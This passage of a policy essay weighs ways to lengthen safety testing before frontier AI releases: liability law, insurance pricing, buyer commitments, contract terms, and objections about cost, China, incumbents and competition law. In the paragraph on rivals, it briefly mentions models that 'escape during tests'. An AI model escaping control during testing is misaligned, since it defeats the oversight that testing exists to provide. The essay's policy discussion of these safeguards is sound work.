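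The EU's new product liability directive moves in this direction. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that sellers put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the seller was careless. Courts can presume the defect or its link to the damage when the technology makes it too hard to prove. But the directive protects individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it, and it does little for people who cannot trace the harm to a model.

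Insurance could bring part of that cost forward, because a developer pays the premium before release, whereas a lawsuit may take years. This would encourage testing only if the insurer charged careful developers less. The discount for four extra weeks of tests would need to exceed the $104m that the delay costs, unless the tests also saved money in other ways. A flat premium would discourage testing, since the insurer would pay for accidents and the developer would keep the gains from an early release. Anthropic has also warned its investors that the largest accidents may be beyond what insurers can cover.

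Buyers can reduce the cost of delay more directly. If several large banks agreed, each in its own contracts, to use no new model until independent results had been public for four weeks, a developer that released early without such results would gain nothing from those banks during those weeks, so a developer that tested first would lose less by waiting. In the release-date example, halving the delay cost of $50m a week doubles the best testing time.

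A contract can cover later versions too. An insurer that has just tested a model on its own letters could demand notice of updates, the right to keep the old version for a few months, and a refund if the new one fails the same test. These terms would protect the insurer even if no other customer asked for them. But only a large buyer has much power to negotiate, and large buyers don't always want more caution. The US military, for example, pressed Anthropic for fewer restrictions on how it could use Claude.

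### Objections to making everyone wait

The most obvious objection to waiting is its cost. The $104m for four weeks of delay is about 0.6% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company could afford that for one major release, but it could become a serious burden if every update had to wait as long. Customers also lose the use of a better model, which some might have used to find security flaws or treat patients. Belfield replies that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs, and that the extra rules would not apply to low-risk training. His answer is convincing on the expense of tests and paperwork but weaker on the lost time, so the rules should depend on how much a model has changed.

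Opponents of a slowdown also argue that it would let China overtake the United States. CBS News reports this argument along with objections from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives", and from the investor David Sacks, who wants the companies to manage the risks themselves. Sacks has a point that the companies know their systems best, but they also bear the cost of waiting, which gives them a reason not to wait.

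The risk of losing ground to competitors depends on whether developers pause research or only delay a release. By one estimate, freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A seven-week halt to all American research could use up about 40% of that lead. But delaying one release by seven weeks need not slow research, because the developer can keep using the model internally. The delay may also hold followers back, since competitors can train their own models on a released model's answers. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this in GPT-6.2. Rules on release therefore risk less of the lead than rules on training, but they do less about models that escape during tests. A long pause in training would need China's cooperation, including its consent to the checks on chips.

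Others worry that strict rules would protect the companies that already lead. A developer with thousands of employees can afford lawyers and auditors, while a new rival may not be able to. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by using a revenue threshold to exempt small companies from most of its duties. But a small company could still build a dangerous model, so a better threshold would combine company size with what the model can do. Voluntary restraint can favour incumbents too. When Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, it also decided which companies could repair their software first. If two or three developers keep the strongest models to themselves, smaller firms will have to compete without them. A public rule on who may apply for access would be fairer than a list the seller draws up.

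Competition law can also make it risky for developers to agree to wait. American and European law generally forbid rivals to agree to limit what they sell, because such agreements tend to raise prices. Two developers that privately fixed a release date for their next models would run a serious legal risk, even if both wanted more time for tests. An agreement not to train beyond a common limit, as Pachocki proposes, might look similar to a regulator. Developers can more safely agree on how to run a test, share information about dangerous flaws, and each publish their own plans without negotiating over dates or prices. In the United States, they can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement, but private plaintiffs can still sue regardless of its answer. A law that set the waiting time would avoid most of this risk, since developers would be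 obeying a rule instead of making a deal.
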